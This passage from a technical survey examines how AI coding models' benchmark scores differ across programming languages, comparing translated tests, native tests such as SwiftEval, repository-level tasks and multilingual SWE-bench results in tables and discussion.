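| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 74.0% | 75.8% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 66.5% | 47.7% | 49.4% | 57.6% |
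| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 62.4% | 62.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 63.6% | 65.7% | 61.9% | 59.9% | 52.4% | 61.9% | 61.7% | 43.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 64.4% | 44.2% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 29.9% | 2.8% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba) | 27.5% | 26.9% | 6.3% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 24.7% | 24.6% | 24.5% |

gpt-oss-120b scores within 1.2 points of its Python result in eight of the other eleven languages, but 5 points lower in PHP, 14 lower in C# and 17 lower in Scala. C# is one of the most widely used languages, so a shortage of training examples is unlikely to be the only reason for the lower scores.

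Even the strongest models rank differently from one language to another. Qwen3-235B-Thinking beats DeepSeek-R1 by nearly 8 points in Python but trails it by 15 in Rust and 13 in Ruby. Each score varies by only two to four points between runs, so noise doesn't explain the reversal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking is also slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b in Python but 23 points behind it in Rust.

Some of the scores probably reflect something other than programming ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 6.3% in JavaScript but 28.8% in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type declarations, so a model that can write one can write the other. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 22.6% in JavaScript, so the larger one may have failed on a detail such as how to read the input. Ivanova and colleagues warn that the strict format can cause such failures. Every language also has the same time limit of six seconds per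 test, which is looser for C++ than for Python and may be why the first four models in the table did slightly better in C++.

The 24 models average about 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, between 33% and 39% in most other languages, and below 29% in Scala. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the models are overfitted to Python. However, four of the models inflate Python's average lead because they favor it far more than the rest do. Without those four, Python's lead over Java shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.9, and its lead over Rust shrinks from 15 points to 9.

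### What Python specialisation costs

Developers often train a general code model further on Python. CodeGen and Meta's Code Llama, for example, each came in a multilingual version and a Python version. The extra training would make sense if customers write Python, or if they mostly judge models by HumanEval scores. Cassano and colleagues tested only the multilingual CodeGen, so their results don't show how the extra Python training affects performance in other languages.

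OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, the Nvidia model in the table, had no explicit training in multiple programming languages, according to Ivanova and colleagues. It scored 64.4% in Python, practically the same as gpt-oss-20b, but 2.8% in Rust, where gpt-oss-20b scored 61.9%. Among the 24 models, it ranks fourth in Python, 22nd in Rust and 18th by average score over the 12 languages. That average is 22.7%, slightly below the 23.0% of Seed-Coder-8B, a small model that scored only 22.1% in Python.

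Another Nvidia model of the same size, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1, scored 56.0% in Python and 1.1% in Rust.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size as OpenReasoning-Nemotron but doesn't reason at length, solved less than half as many Python problems but did better in seven of the other eleven languages. Its scores are low but vary little between languages, apart from the odd result in JavaScript. On a Python leaderboard, it would look like a much weaker model overall.

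The specialised model kept some of its skill outside Python, and it beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in C++ and Java. Its pass@5 was 78.4% in Python, 69.2% in C++ and 66.2% in Java. The gap between its Python and C++ scores shrank from 20 points with one attempt to 9 with five, which suggests that it often had a working method but implemented it unreliably. In Rust, its pass@5 was only 10.9%.

### Do gains in Python carry over?

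Ivanova and colleagues also tested some models in more than one version or setting. OpenAI's gpt-oss models can be set to reason more or less before they answer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has one version that answers directly and another that reasons first. The table shows how many percentage points the extra reasoning added in each language.

| Change | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
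| gpt-oss-120b, low to medium effort | +15.1 | +16.9 | +18.1 | +14.5 | +11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low to medium effort | +17.4 | +17.8 | +17.3 | +19.9 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, direct version to reasoning version | +30.2 | +33.1 | +21.7 | +8.2 | +29.5 |

Longer reasoning helped the OpenAI models almost as much in every other language as in Python. Only the length of reasoning changed between the two settings, so this is good evidence that working out the algorithm is largely independent of the language.

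The Qwen models also differ in their training, and the reasoning version gained 30 points in Python but only 8 each in Rust and Ruby. A likely reason is that Alibaba's reasoning training contained little Rust or Ruby, though the scores alone can't show this. A developer who tested only Python would have missed how much smaller the gain was in the other two languages.

### When the program compiles, Rust is as good as Python

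The argument for trusting a Python score as a guide to other languages is that solving a programming problem mostly means finding a method, which doesn't depend on the language. A model that can find the method should be able to write it in Java with little extra difficulty, as an experienced programmer can.

In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) stress the differences between languages, but their data support this idea. They asked six models to solve 1,651 contest problems from CodeNet, a public IBM collection, in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Each model wrote five answers to each problem in each language, and the researchers recorded whether an answer failed to compile, crashed, ran out of time or gave a wrong result. The last column below gives the share of compiled Rust answers that passed.

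| Model | Python, passed | Rust, passed | Rust, failed to compile | Rust, passed among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 67% | 6% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 55% | 6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 34% | 29% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41% | 31% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 24% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 25% | 31% | 36% |

All six models score 2 to 14 points lower in Rust than in Python. Nearly the whole gap comes from code that Rust's compiler rejects. Among the Rust programs that compile, the share of correct ones is at least as high as in Python for every model. Rust has strict rules, particularly about which part of a program may use a piece of data at a given moment, and the smaller models often break them.

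The last column slightly overstates Rust's performance, because short and easy programs are more likely to compile. Code that doesn't compile is useless as it stands, but the models can use the compiler's error message to fix it. Sending that message back to the model, for up to two more attempts, consistently raised the scores.

The ranking of the models was also nearly the same in all five languages. The top four kept their order, and only the bottom two, which were one or two points apart, changed places. One weakness of this evidence is that CodeNet dates from 2021, so the models may have seen many of its solutions in training, most often in C++ and Python, its two most common languages.

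*Green AI*, however, found that the ranking of small models changed with the language. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder was the most accurate of them in Python but less competitive in Java and Rust, where a 16-billion-parameter model led. The paper used McEval, which Ivanova and colleagues criticize for giving each language different problems, so the change in ranking may be partly due to the problems rather than the languages.

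### The strongest models of 2026

The best evidence that a Python score predicts performance in other languages comes from the strongest models. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 99 LeetCode problems in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript, with one attempt at each. Twelve of the models solved more than 90%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7%. The share of rejected answers ranged from 2.6% in TypeScript to 4.2% in C++, a difference smaller than the random variation in most of the results above.

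Rua and colleagues also paired each model with each problem, which gives 1,287 pairs. The result was the same in all seven languages for 89.7% of the pairs, and they conclude that a model usually solves a problem in every language or in none.

| Result across the seven languages | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Solved in all of them | 1,148 |
| Solved in some | 133 |
| Solved in none | 6 |

The "in none" part of that conclusion rests on only six pairs. In 133 of the 139 pairs where the model failed in at least one language, it succeeded in another. The high agreement mostly reflects how easy the problems were for these models, since models that solve almost everything will get matching results across languages.

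Rua and colleagues found that in 89% of model-problem pairs, the model solved the problem in all seven languages. If each model's failures had fallen at random across problems and languages, the figure would have been about 80%. Failures therefore cluster on particular problems, as one would expect if the main difficulty is finding the method. Some of the mixed results, where a model solved a problem in some languages but not others, are also luck, because each model had only one attempt per problem and language.

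Agreement was much lower on longer tasks. Rua and colleagues also used the ten programs of the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, which perform heavy computations such as simulating planets moving under gravity. Only 77 of 130 pairs (59%) had the same result in all seven languages. Scores ranged from 31.4% for GLM-5.3-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which wrote all ten programs correctly in all seven languages. The solutions to both sets of problems are public and almost certainly in the models' training data, so new problems might produce larger gaps.

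Rua and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how fast models' programs run, which can still differ once nearly every answer is correct. They compared the running times of correct LeetCode solutions written in the same language, and ranked the models by how often each one's solutions ran faster than the others'. The ranking depends on the language. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, came first in Python and PHP, while GPT-6 Astra came first in the other five languages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was tenth in Python but second in C++. On average, 75% of pairs of models ranked in the same order in two languages, compared with about 86% if the language made no difference.

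The top rankings changed less between languages than the middle ones. GPT-6 Astra was in the top five in every language and tied with Opus 5.5 for first overall, because there was no statistically significant difference between them.

### Are the gaps shrinking?

The gap between Python and other languages has narrowed for the best models and the most common languages. In 2022, Codex did reliably worse on HumanEval in 14 of 18 other languages than in Python. In 2026, the leading models solve nearly all of the short problems in any of seven popular languages. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since two scores near 100% can't be far apart. But in the PROBE results, the stronger model also had a smaller gap well below the ceiling. GPT-4.1-mini solved 70% of the problems in Python and scored only 3 points lower in Rust, while the weaker models scored around 10 to 14 points lower.

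The trend is different for functional languages such as Haskell and OCaml, in which programmers build programs mainly out of functions and rarely change a value once it is set. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compared three generations of OpenAI models in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java. GPT-5 wrote about three times as many correct programs as GPT-3.5, but the gap between Java and the other languages grew. GPT-3.5 solved 22.2% of the problems in Java and 19.3% in Scala, about 3 points fewer. GPT-5 solved 52.2% in Scala, about 9 points fewer than in Java, and only 42.3% in Haskell.

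The gap between Java and Scala tripled in points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, but it hardly changed as a proportion. Scala's score was 87% of Java's for GPT-3.5 and about 85% for GPT-5. Better models did not close the gap by either measure. Like the smaller models in Rust, these models often wrote Haskell and OCaml code that failed to compile because of syntax or type errors.

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and tested five strong models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. The models were also tested on the same problems in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles and hardly anyone uses. GitHub has about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs read like scripts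 for a play.

The prompt included the full documentation of each language, but the best result was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80. GPT-5.4 achieved it in Befunge-98, where the program is a grid of characters and execution moves around the grid, after receiving the results of its failed attempts. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average.

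These languages are hard by design as well as rare, so the result can't show how much of the collapse comes from a lack of training data. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. This program reads two characters, adds their numeric codes and prints the character with the resulting code:

```text
,>,<[->+<]>.
```

To add 12 and 30 typed as ordinary numbers, the program would also have to turn the digits into values and the sum back into digits, one step at a time. An experienced Python programmer would struggle with that too. The experiment still shows that a model can get a perfect score in Python and fail almost completely in another language, even on the same problems and with the manual available.

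Models that can run code as they work may be able to get around this. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested coding agents on four of the five languages. As the title indicates, the agents adapt by metaprogramming, or writing a program that writes the program. An agent can write this generator in a language it handles well, and the generator outputs the Brainfuck.

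## What do translated tests still miss about other languages?

Every problem in a translated test was first written in Python, as a short function that takes plain values, such as numbers or lists, and returns another plain value that one assertion can check. Even a perfect translation keeps this form, so it does not test much of what separates another language from Python.

In Rust, for example, every value has one owner. Passing a list to a function transfers ownership unless the function only borrows the list, and the compiler rejects a program that uses the list after giving it up. The Rust version of HumanEval problem 136 takes ownership of its list and returns two new numbers, so these rules barely matter. C++ programmers who allocate memory by hand must also release it, but the translated problems use library types that do both automatically. Swift programmers build much of their code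 around protocols, which list the functions a type must provide, but no HumanEval problem requires a new type.

A translated HumanEval could not contain the following task, which suits Go, a language designed to make concurrency (running several things at once) easy. The function `mapLimit` must apply a function `f` to every number in a list and return the results in the original order. It should run several calls at the same time, but never more than `limit`.

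```go
func mapLimit(items []int, limit int, f func(int) int) []int {
    results := make([]int, len(items))
    for i, item := range items {
        results[i] = f(item)
    }
    return results
}
```

This answer is an ordinary loop that makes one call at a time. It returns the right list every time, so it would pass any test that only compares outputs. But if each call waits a second for a website, a hundred items take a hundred seconds, while running ten calls at once would take about ten seconds. To catch the mistake, the test has to supply an `f` that records how many calls to it are running at once. MultiPL-E's compilers couldn't produce that `f` in Go because they don't convert function bodies.

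### 28 problems written for Swift

Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025), in *SwiftEval*, looked for a good test of Swift, Apple's language for writing apps. Of the 27 existing tests they found, only four included Swift, always as a translation from another language. They rejected these translations after examining them.

HumanEval-XL, a translated test by Peng, Chai and Li (2024), combines 12 programming languages with 23 human ones. In 27% of its Swift problems, an argument has the type `AnyHashable`, which accepts almost anything, so the compiler can't tell whether the value is a number or text. The translation also ignores optional values, which Swift uses to mark that a result may be missing, so models had to return the text "none" where a Swift programmer would return `nil`.

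MultiPL-E's Swift version of HumanEval has eight problems that no model solved even once. Some use the reserved word `operator` as an argument label. Another is tested against Python's rounding, which Swift's `round` doesn't follow. If all eight are impossible, they lower every model's Swift score by about five points. About 10% of the MBPP problems had serious faults involving tuples. One requires a function that turns a list of any length into a tuple, which is impossible because a Swift tuple has a fixed size.

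MultiPL-E translates with fixed rules, and so did Athiwaratkun and colleagues, whose translation supplied the code in HumanEval-XL. The use of language models as translators, which Petrukha and colleagues partly blame, therefore doesn't explain the problems in these two tests. The rules favor general types, which probably explains `AnyHashable`, a choice that a Swift programmer reading the problems would have noticed.

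An experienced Swift engineer wrote SwiftEval's 28 problems from scratch. Each has a description, some surrounding code, a point where the model starts writing, and three to five unit tests. Some require a whole class instead of a function. The tasks include running another program with arguments, comparing version numbers, and building a cache that holds a limited number of items.

Petrukha and colleagues ran 44 models, with 20 answers per problem, and compared the scores with the same models' Python scores on HumanEval:

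| Model | HumanEval (Python) | Rank | SwiftEval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 2 | 88.9% | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.2% | 6 | 87.1% | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 21 | 81.3% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 92.7% | 1 | 79.1% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.4% | 5 | 40.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 78.6% | 17 | 17.5% | 36 |

GPT-4 Turbo and the small Qwen model are level on HumanEval but 47 points apart on SwiftEval. Of the 44 models, 41 did worse on SwiftEval, and small models usually lost the most. GPT-3.5 scored 13 points higher on SwiftEval, so the Swift problems aren't simply harder.

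Petrukha and colleagues suspect that small models had memorized HumanEval, because model size correlates more weakly with HumanEval scores (0.30) than with SwiftEval scores (0.50). The difference could also arise because small models know less Swift. Of the 24,640 answers, 12,518 didn't compile and 2,153 compiled but failed a test. About 82% of the answers that compiled were correct, similar to the Rust results from Nogueira and colleagues.

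The comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from writing native problems, because the Swift problems differ from the Python ones in content as well as language. Scores on a corrected Swift translation of HumanEval would have separated the two effects. The published margins of error, at most about four points either way, cover only random variation in the sampled answers. One problem out of 28 is worth 3.6 points, so another engineer's 28 problems could easily give different scores. A gap of 47 points would probably remain with different problems, but GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo might not.

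### Classes in six languages

In *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 code tests and found only two about object-oriented programming, one in Python and one in Java. They built MultiOOP to test whether models can write classes in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python.

Wang and colleagues also built their test by translation. They started from 431 Python problems and dropped 164 they considered unsuitable for other languages. Some of these required a class to inherit from several others, which Java and C# don't allow. Dropping them made the test fairer, but it also removed cases where the languages differ from the remaining 267 problems.

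One of the original Python problems is to find the n-th "ugly number", a whole number whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. The answer must be a class that stores n, computes the result in a private function (one meant only for code inside the class) and returns it from a public function. The class only wraps a computation that a HumanEval-style function could do.

Wang and colleagues report the ordinary pass@k and a stricter score called pass@o, which also checks that the code contains the required elements, such as the names of the class and its functions. These are GPT-4o mini's results with one attempt:

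| Language | Passes the tests (pass@1) | Also has the required elements (pass@o) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| PHP | 57.6% | 4.4% |
| JavaScript | 52.4% | 30.4% |
| C++ | 23.1% | 15.3% |
| C# | 21.7% | 12.6% |
| Java | 17.0% | 0.8% |

The paper's abstract mislabels pass@o figures as pass@1. It contrasts 48.06% in Python with at most 15.26% in the other languages, but that maximum leaves out JavaScript. On actual pass@1, PHP is level with Python.

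More than nine in ten of the PHP programs that passed every test failed the check for required elements. Other models show nearly the same drop in PHP. The cause seems at least as likely to be a fault in the translated checking rules as a weakness the models have only in PHP, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

The abstract also reports a drop of up to 65.6 points compared with function-level tests such as HumanEval. The results table gives the same number, but as the gap between pass@15 and the stricter score for GPT-4o mini in PHP, so it may not be a comparison with HumanEval at all. Petrukha and colleagues measured 87.2% for GPT-4o mini on HumanEval, and the model scored 58.9% on the Python part of MultiOOP. By this rough comparison, the score drops 28 points without any change of language.

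Part of the difficulty seems to be the unusual format. The open model StarCoder2's pass@o in Java rose from 5.3% to 14.6% when the prompt included a few solved examples. The order of the models was fairly stable across languages. GPT-4o mini had the best pass@1 in all six, and Qwen2.5-14B came second in five but eighth in C#.

### Code that has to fit a project

Most professional code belongs to a project that has a build system, which compiles the parts in the right order, and depends on particular versions of outside libraries. A function with the right algorithm can still stop the whole project from compiling, for example by importing a library the project doesn't have.

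*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such projects. Its 2,590 tasks come from 58 open-source repositories in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. In 2,324 tasks, the model writes one missing function, averaging 29 lines. In 150, it writes a missing file of about 900 lines. In the other 116, it writes complete projects, each once from a description alone and once with a skeleton of files and interfaces to fill in. An answer counts as correct only if the project builds and passes all the relevant tests.

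A different system did best at each size. GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder did best on functions. RepoCoder is a 2023 method that searches the project for related code, writes a draft and then uses the draft to search again. GPT-5.4 in the newer Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best on files. The agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from a skeleton, did best on projects.

| Language | Functions | Files | Projects |
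|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 78.5% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Go | 72.2% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Java | 65.4% | 82.8% | 18.2% |
| JavaScript | 77.3% | 88.5% | 45.5% |
| Python | 42.1% | 61.5% | 30.8% |
| All | 71.7% | 76.7% | 31.0% |

Python, usually the best language on translated tests, comes last for functions and files. The compiler may be part of the reason. A C++ compiler rejects many mistakes, such as an argument of the wrong type, before any test runs, while in Python they can stay hidden until a test runs the faulty line. When GPT-5.4 wrote files without an agent, 24 of the 47 C++ files built and 22 of those passed every test. All 13 Python files built, but only five passed. Length doesn't explain Python's result, since all 13 of its files are among the shorter ones.

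That explains when the failures appear, but not why Python has more of them. The Python projects may be harder or have stricter tests. Yang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the task descriptions and add tests to projects that had too few. The original Java tests ran only 31% of the code on average. The added tests had to pass on the original code, but differences between languages may partly reflect how well those tests made up for the missing ones.

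Complete projects are hard for other reasons. Claude Code passed all the tests for 13 of the 58 projects when it started from scratch, and for 18 when it was given a skeleton. But the skeleton lowered the share of projects that built from 74% to 62%, because the code had to match interfaces someone else had designed. For Java, that share fell from 82% to 27%, though with only 11 to 13 projects per language, a single project changes a language's share by eight or nine percentage points.

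A method that works well in Python may do badly in other languages. ChatDev is a system in which several copies of a model play the roles of a software team. Using GPT-5.4, it built 12 of the 13 Python projects from scratch, but fewer than half of the projects in each of the other four languages. For single functions, the method HCP beat RepoCoder in Python, 45.2% to 42.1%, but did worse than RepoCoder in every other language. HCP's lead in Python was only eight functions out of 252 and could be luck, but a team that tested only in Python would have picked the method that was worse overall.

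### Fixing real bugs beyond Python

SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in GitHub projects, also started with Python. According to its website, the original set has 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories. Kabir Khandpur and the SWE-bench team later made SWE-bench Multilingual, with 300 issues from 42 repositories in nine other languages. Khandpur warns that many agents are effectively overfitted to the Python set because they rely on tools that work only with Python code.

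In early results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 63% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 Python issues, but only 43% in the multilingual set. The table below compares these results with the scores of a newer agent from *SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of how to collect training data for coding agents.

| Language | Issues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agent from *SWE-Trail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 58.1% | 75.2% |
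| Java | 43 | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| PHP | 43 | 48.8% | 72.1% |
| Ruby | 44 | 43.2% | 64.4% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 34.9% | 68.2% |
| Go | 42 | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 28.6% | 69.0% |
| All | 300 | 42.7% | 65.7% |

C and C++ rose from last place to nearly level with the other languages, while Go hardly changed. Both agents did best in Rust, even though the short Rust programs that small models write often fail to compile.

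Results vary widely between projects in the same language. Among Go projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed two of 14 issues in Caddy and three of five in Terraform. Khandpur suggests that some languages may have harder issues, and used the number of lines in the human fix as a rough measure of difficulty. But the Rust fixes were longer on average, and the agent still did best in Rust.

The gap between the multilingual set and SWE-bench Verified has since narrowed from 20 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about three for Claude Mythos 5, though part of this narrowing is again a ceiling effect. Mythos 5 scored 92.2% on the multilingual set in June 2026 and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a summary of Anthropic's system card in jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.4% on the multilingual set and GPT-5.5 at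 76.8%.

The strongest agents can now also fix most issues in less common languages. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) collected 202 issues from 129 repositories in 13 languages that other tests rarely cover, and the best of nine systems fixed 81.5% of them with one attempt per issue.

These tests still leave out some of the hardest parts of working on a project. Khandpur discarded about 30% of the candidate repositories because they wouldn't build on his machine or took too long to build or test, and he wrote the installation commands for each issue by hand. The median fix is ten lines long. A high score therefore shows that an agent can repair a project that somebody else has already set up.

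### Problems described only in English

HumanEval, MBPP and APPS also describe their problems only in English. A programmer who writes requests in Greek or Vietnamese can't tell from these scores what to expect. Many tests that cover several programming languages have the same limit. For SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, Khandpur chose only repositories that work mainly in English.

HumanEval-XL varies both the human language of the prompt and the programming language of the solution. Peng, Chai and Li started from the translations of HumanEval into other programming languages by Athiwaratkun and colleagues, and had GPT-4 translate the problem descriptions from English into other human languages and back. They kept a translation only if BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, scored the back-translation above 0.95 against the original English. They discarded a problem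 if GPT-4 failed three times. This left 80 problems in every combination of 23 human and 12 programming languages, or 22,080 prompts.

In Python, the human language made little difference to the stronger model. Peng, Chai and Li grouped the 23 languages by how much text and data exists for each:

| Group of human languages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most resources (English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Arabic, German) | 62.5% | 78.5% |
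| Middle (such as Russian, Vietnamese, Persian) | 66.4% | 78.8% |
| Fewest (such as Greek, Hebrew, Malay) | 60.4% | 77.6% |

The paper concludes that the group of languages with the fewest resources did consistently worse, but this holds for only three of the five models compared. Scores vary more between individual languages. GPT-4 scored 81.3% in Vietnamese and 71.3% in Greek, a difference of eight problems out of 80.

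The translation method probably makes the gaps between languages look smaller than they are. The filter keeps only descriptions that GPT-4 can translate into another language and back with the meaning intact, which removes wording that is hard to translate. GPT-4 is then tested on its own translations, and its Greek phrasing may suit it better than a Greek programmer's would. The problems were also first written in English, and translation doesn't change what they are about. HumanEval's vowel-counting task, with its special rule for "y", would still be about English spelling if its description were in Greek. The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

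### Comparable problems or native ones?

Defenders of translated tests can reply that comparing languages requires using the same problems in each, which native tests don't provide. If the problem stays the same, a lower score in Rust must come from Rust or from the translation. SwiftEval's 28 problems have no Python version, so a score of 79% on SwiftEval can't be compared with 79% on HumanEval.

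Results for Go conflict across tests. Go is the weakest language for the *SWE-Trail* agent, and in *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where systems write a test that reproduces a reported bug, it was below the overall average for all 12 systems. In PolyCodeEval, however, Go has the best score for complete projects and the second best for files. Python is the only language above average for every system in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, but it is the worst for functions in PolyCodeEval. The projects and tasks differ along with the language, so these scores don't isolate how good models are at Go.

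Even in translated tests, the same description can set a harder task in one language than in another, as with problem 136 in Rust and `special_factorial` in Java.

The reply also matters only to people who want to compare languages. A company that writes iPhone apps in Swift only needs to choose a model, and SwiftEval's ranking is more useful for that than HumanEval's, whatever a score of 79% would mean in Python.

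| Kind of test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Translated functions, such as MultiPL-E | Whether a model does worse in one language than another on the same short tasks | Whether it can use features that the Python problems never needed |
| Problems written for one language, such as SwiftEval | Which model writes better code in that language | Whether the model is weaker there than in Python |
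| Missing code in real projects, such as PolyCodeEval | Whether new code builds and works with existing code, and which method does best in each language | Whether a low score comes from the language or from the projects |
| Real issues, such as SWE-bench Multilingual | Whether an agent can find and repair a fault in a large project | Whether it can set up the project or write it from scratch |

Some benchmarks allow a partial comparison between languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 2,132 issues in eight languages, including Python, and 68 expert annotators helped sort them into three levels of difficulty. A researcher can then compare easy issues in Rust with easy issues in Python, provided that the annotators used the same standard for "easy" in both languages.

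Comparing models' ranks instead of their scores also helps, since harder problems should lower every model's score. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) ran the same models on 60 Python issues and 60 Go issues. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in Python with 36.1%, ahead of GLM-4.7 with 27.2%. In Go, GLM-4.7 came first with 17.2% and Opus 4.5 came third with 15.0%. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 in Python runs from 24% to 48%, so even the ranks are uncertain with so few issues.

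Native tests are often small, because each problem takes skilled work to write or check. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts 43 Rust issues in SWE-bench Multilingual and 239 in *Multi-SWE-bench*, against 500 Python issues in SWE-bench Verified. For a score near 75%, the margin of error from the choice of issues is about 13 points either way with 43 issues, 5.5 with 239 and 4 with 500.
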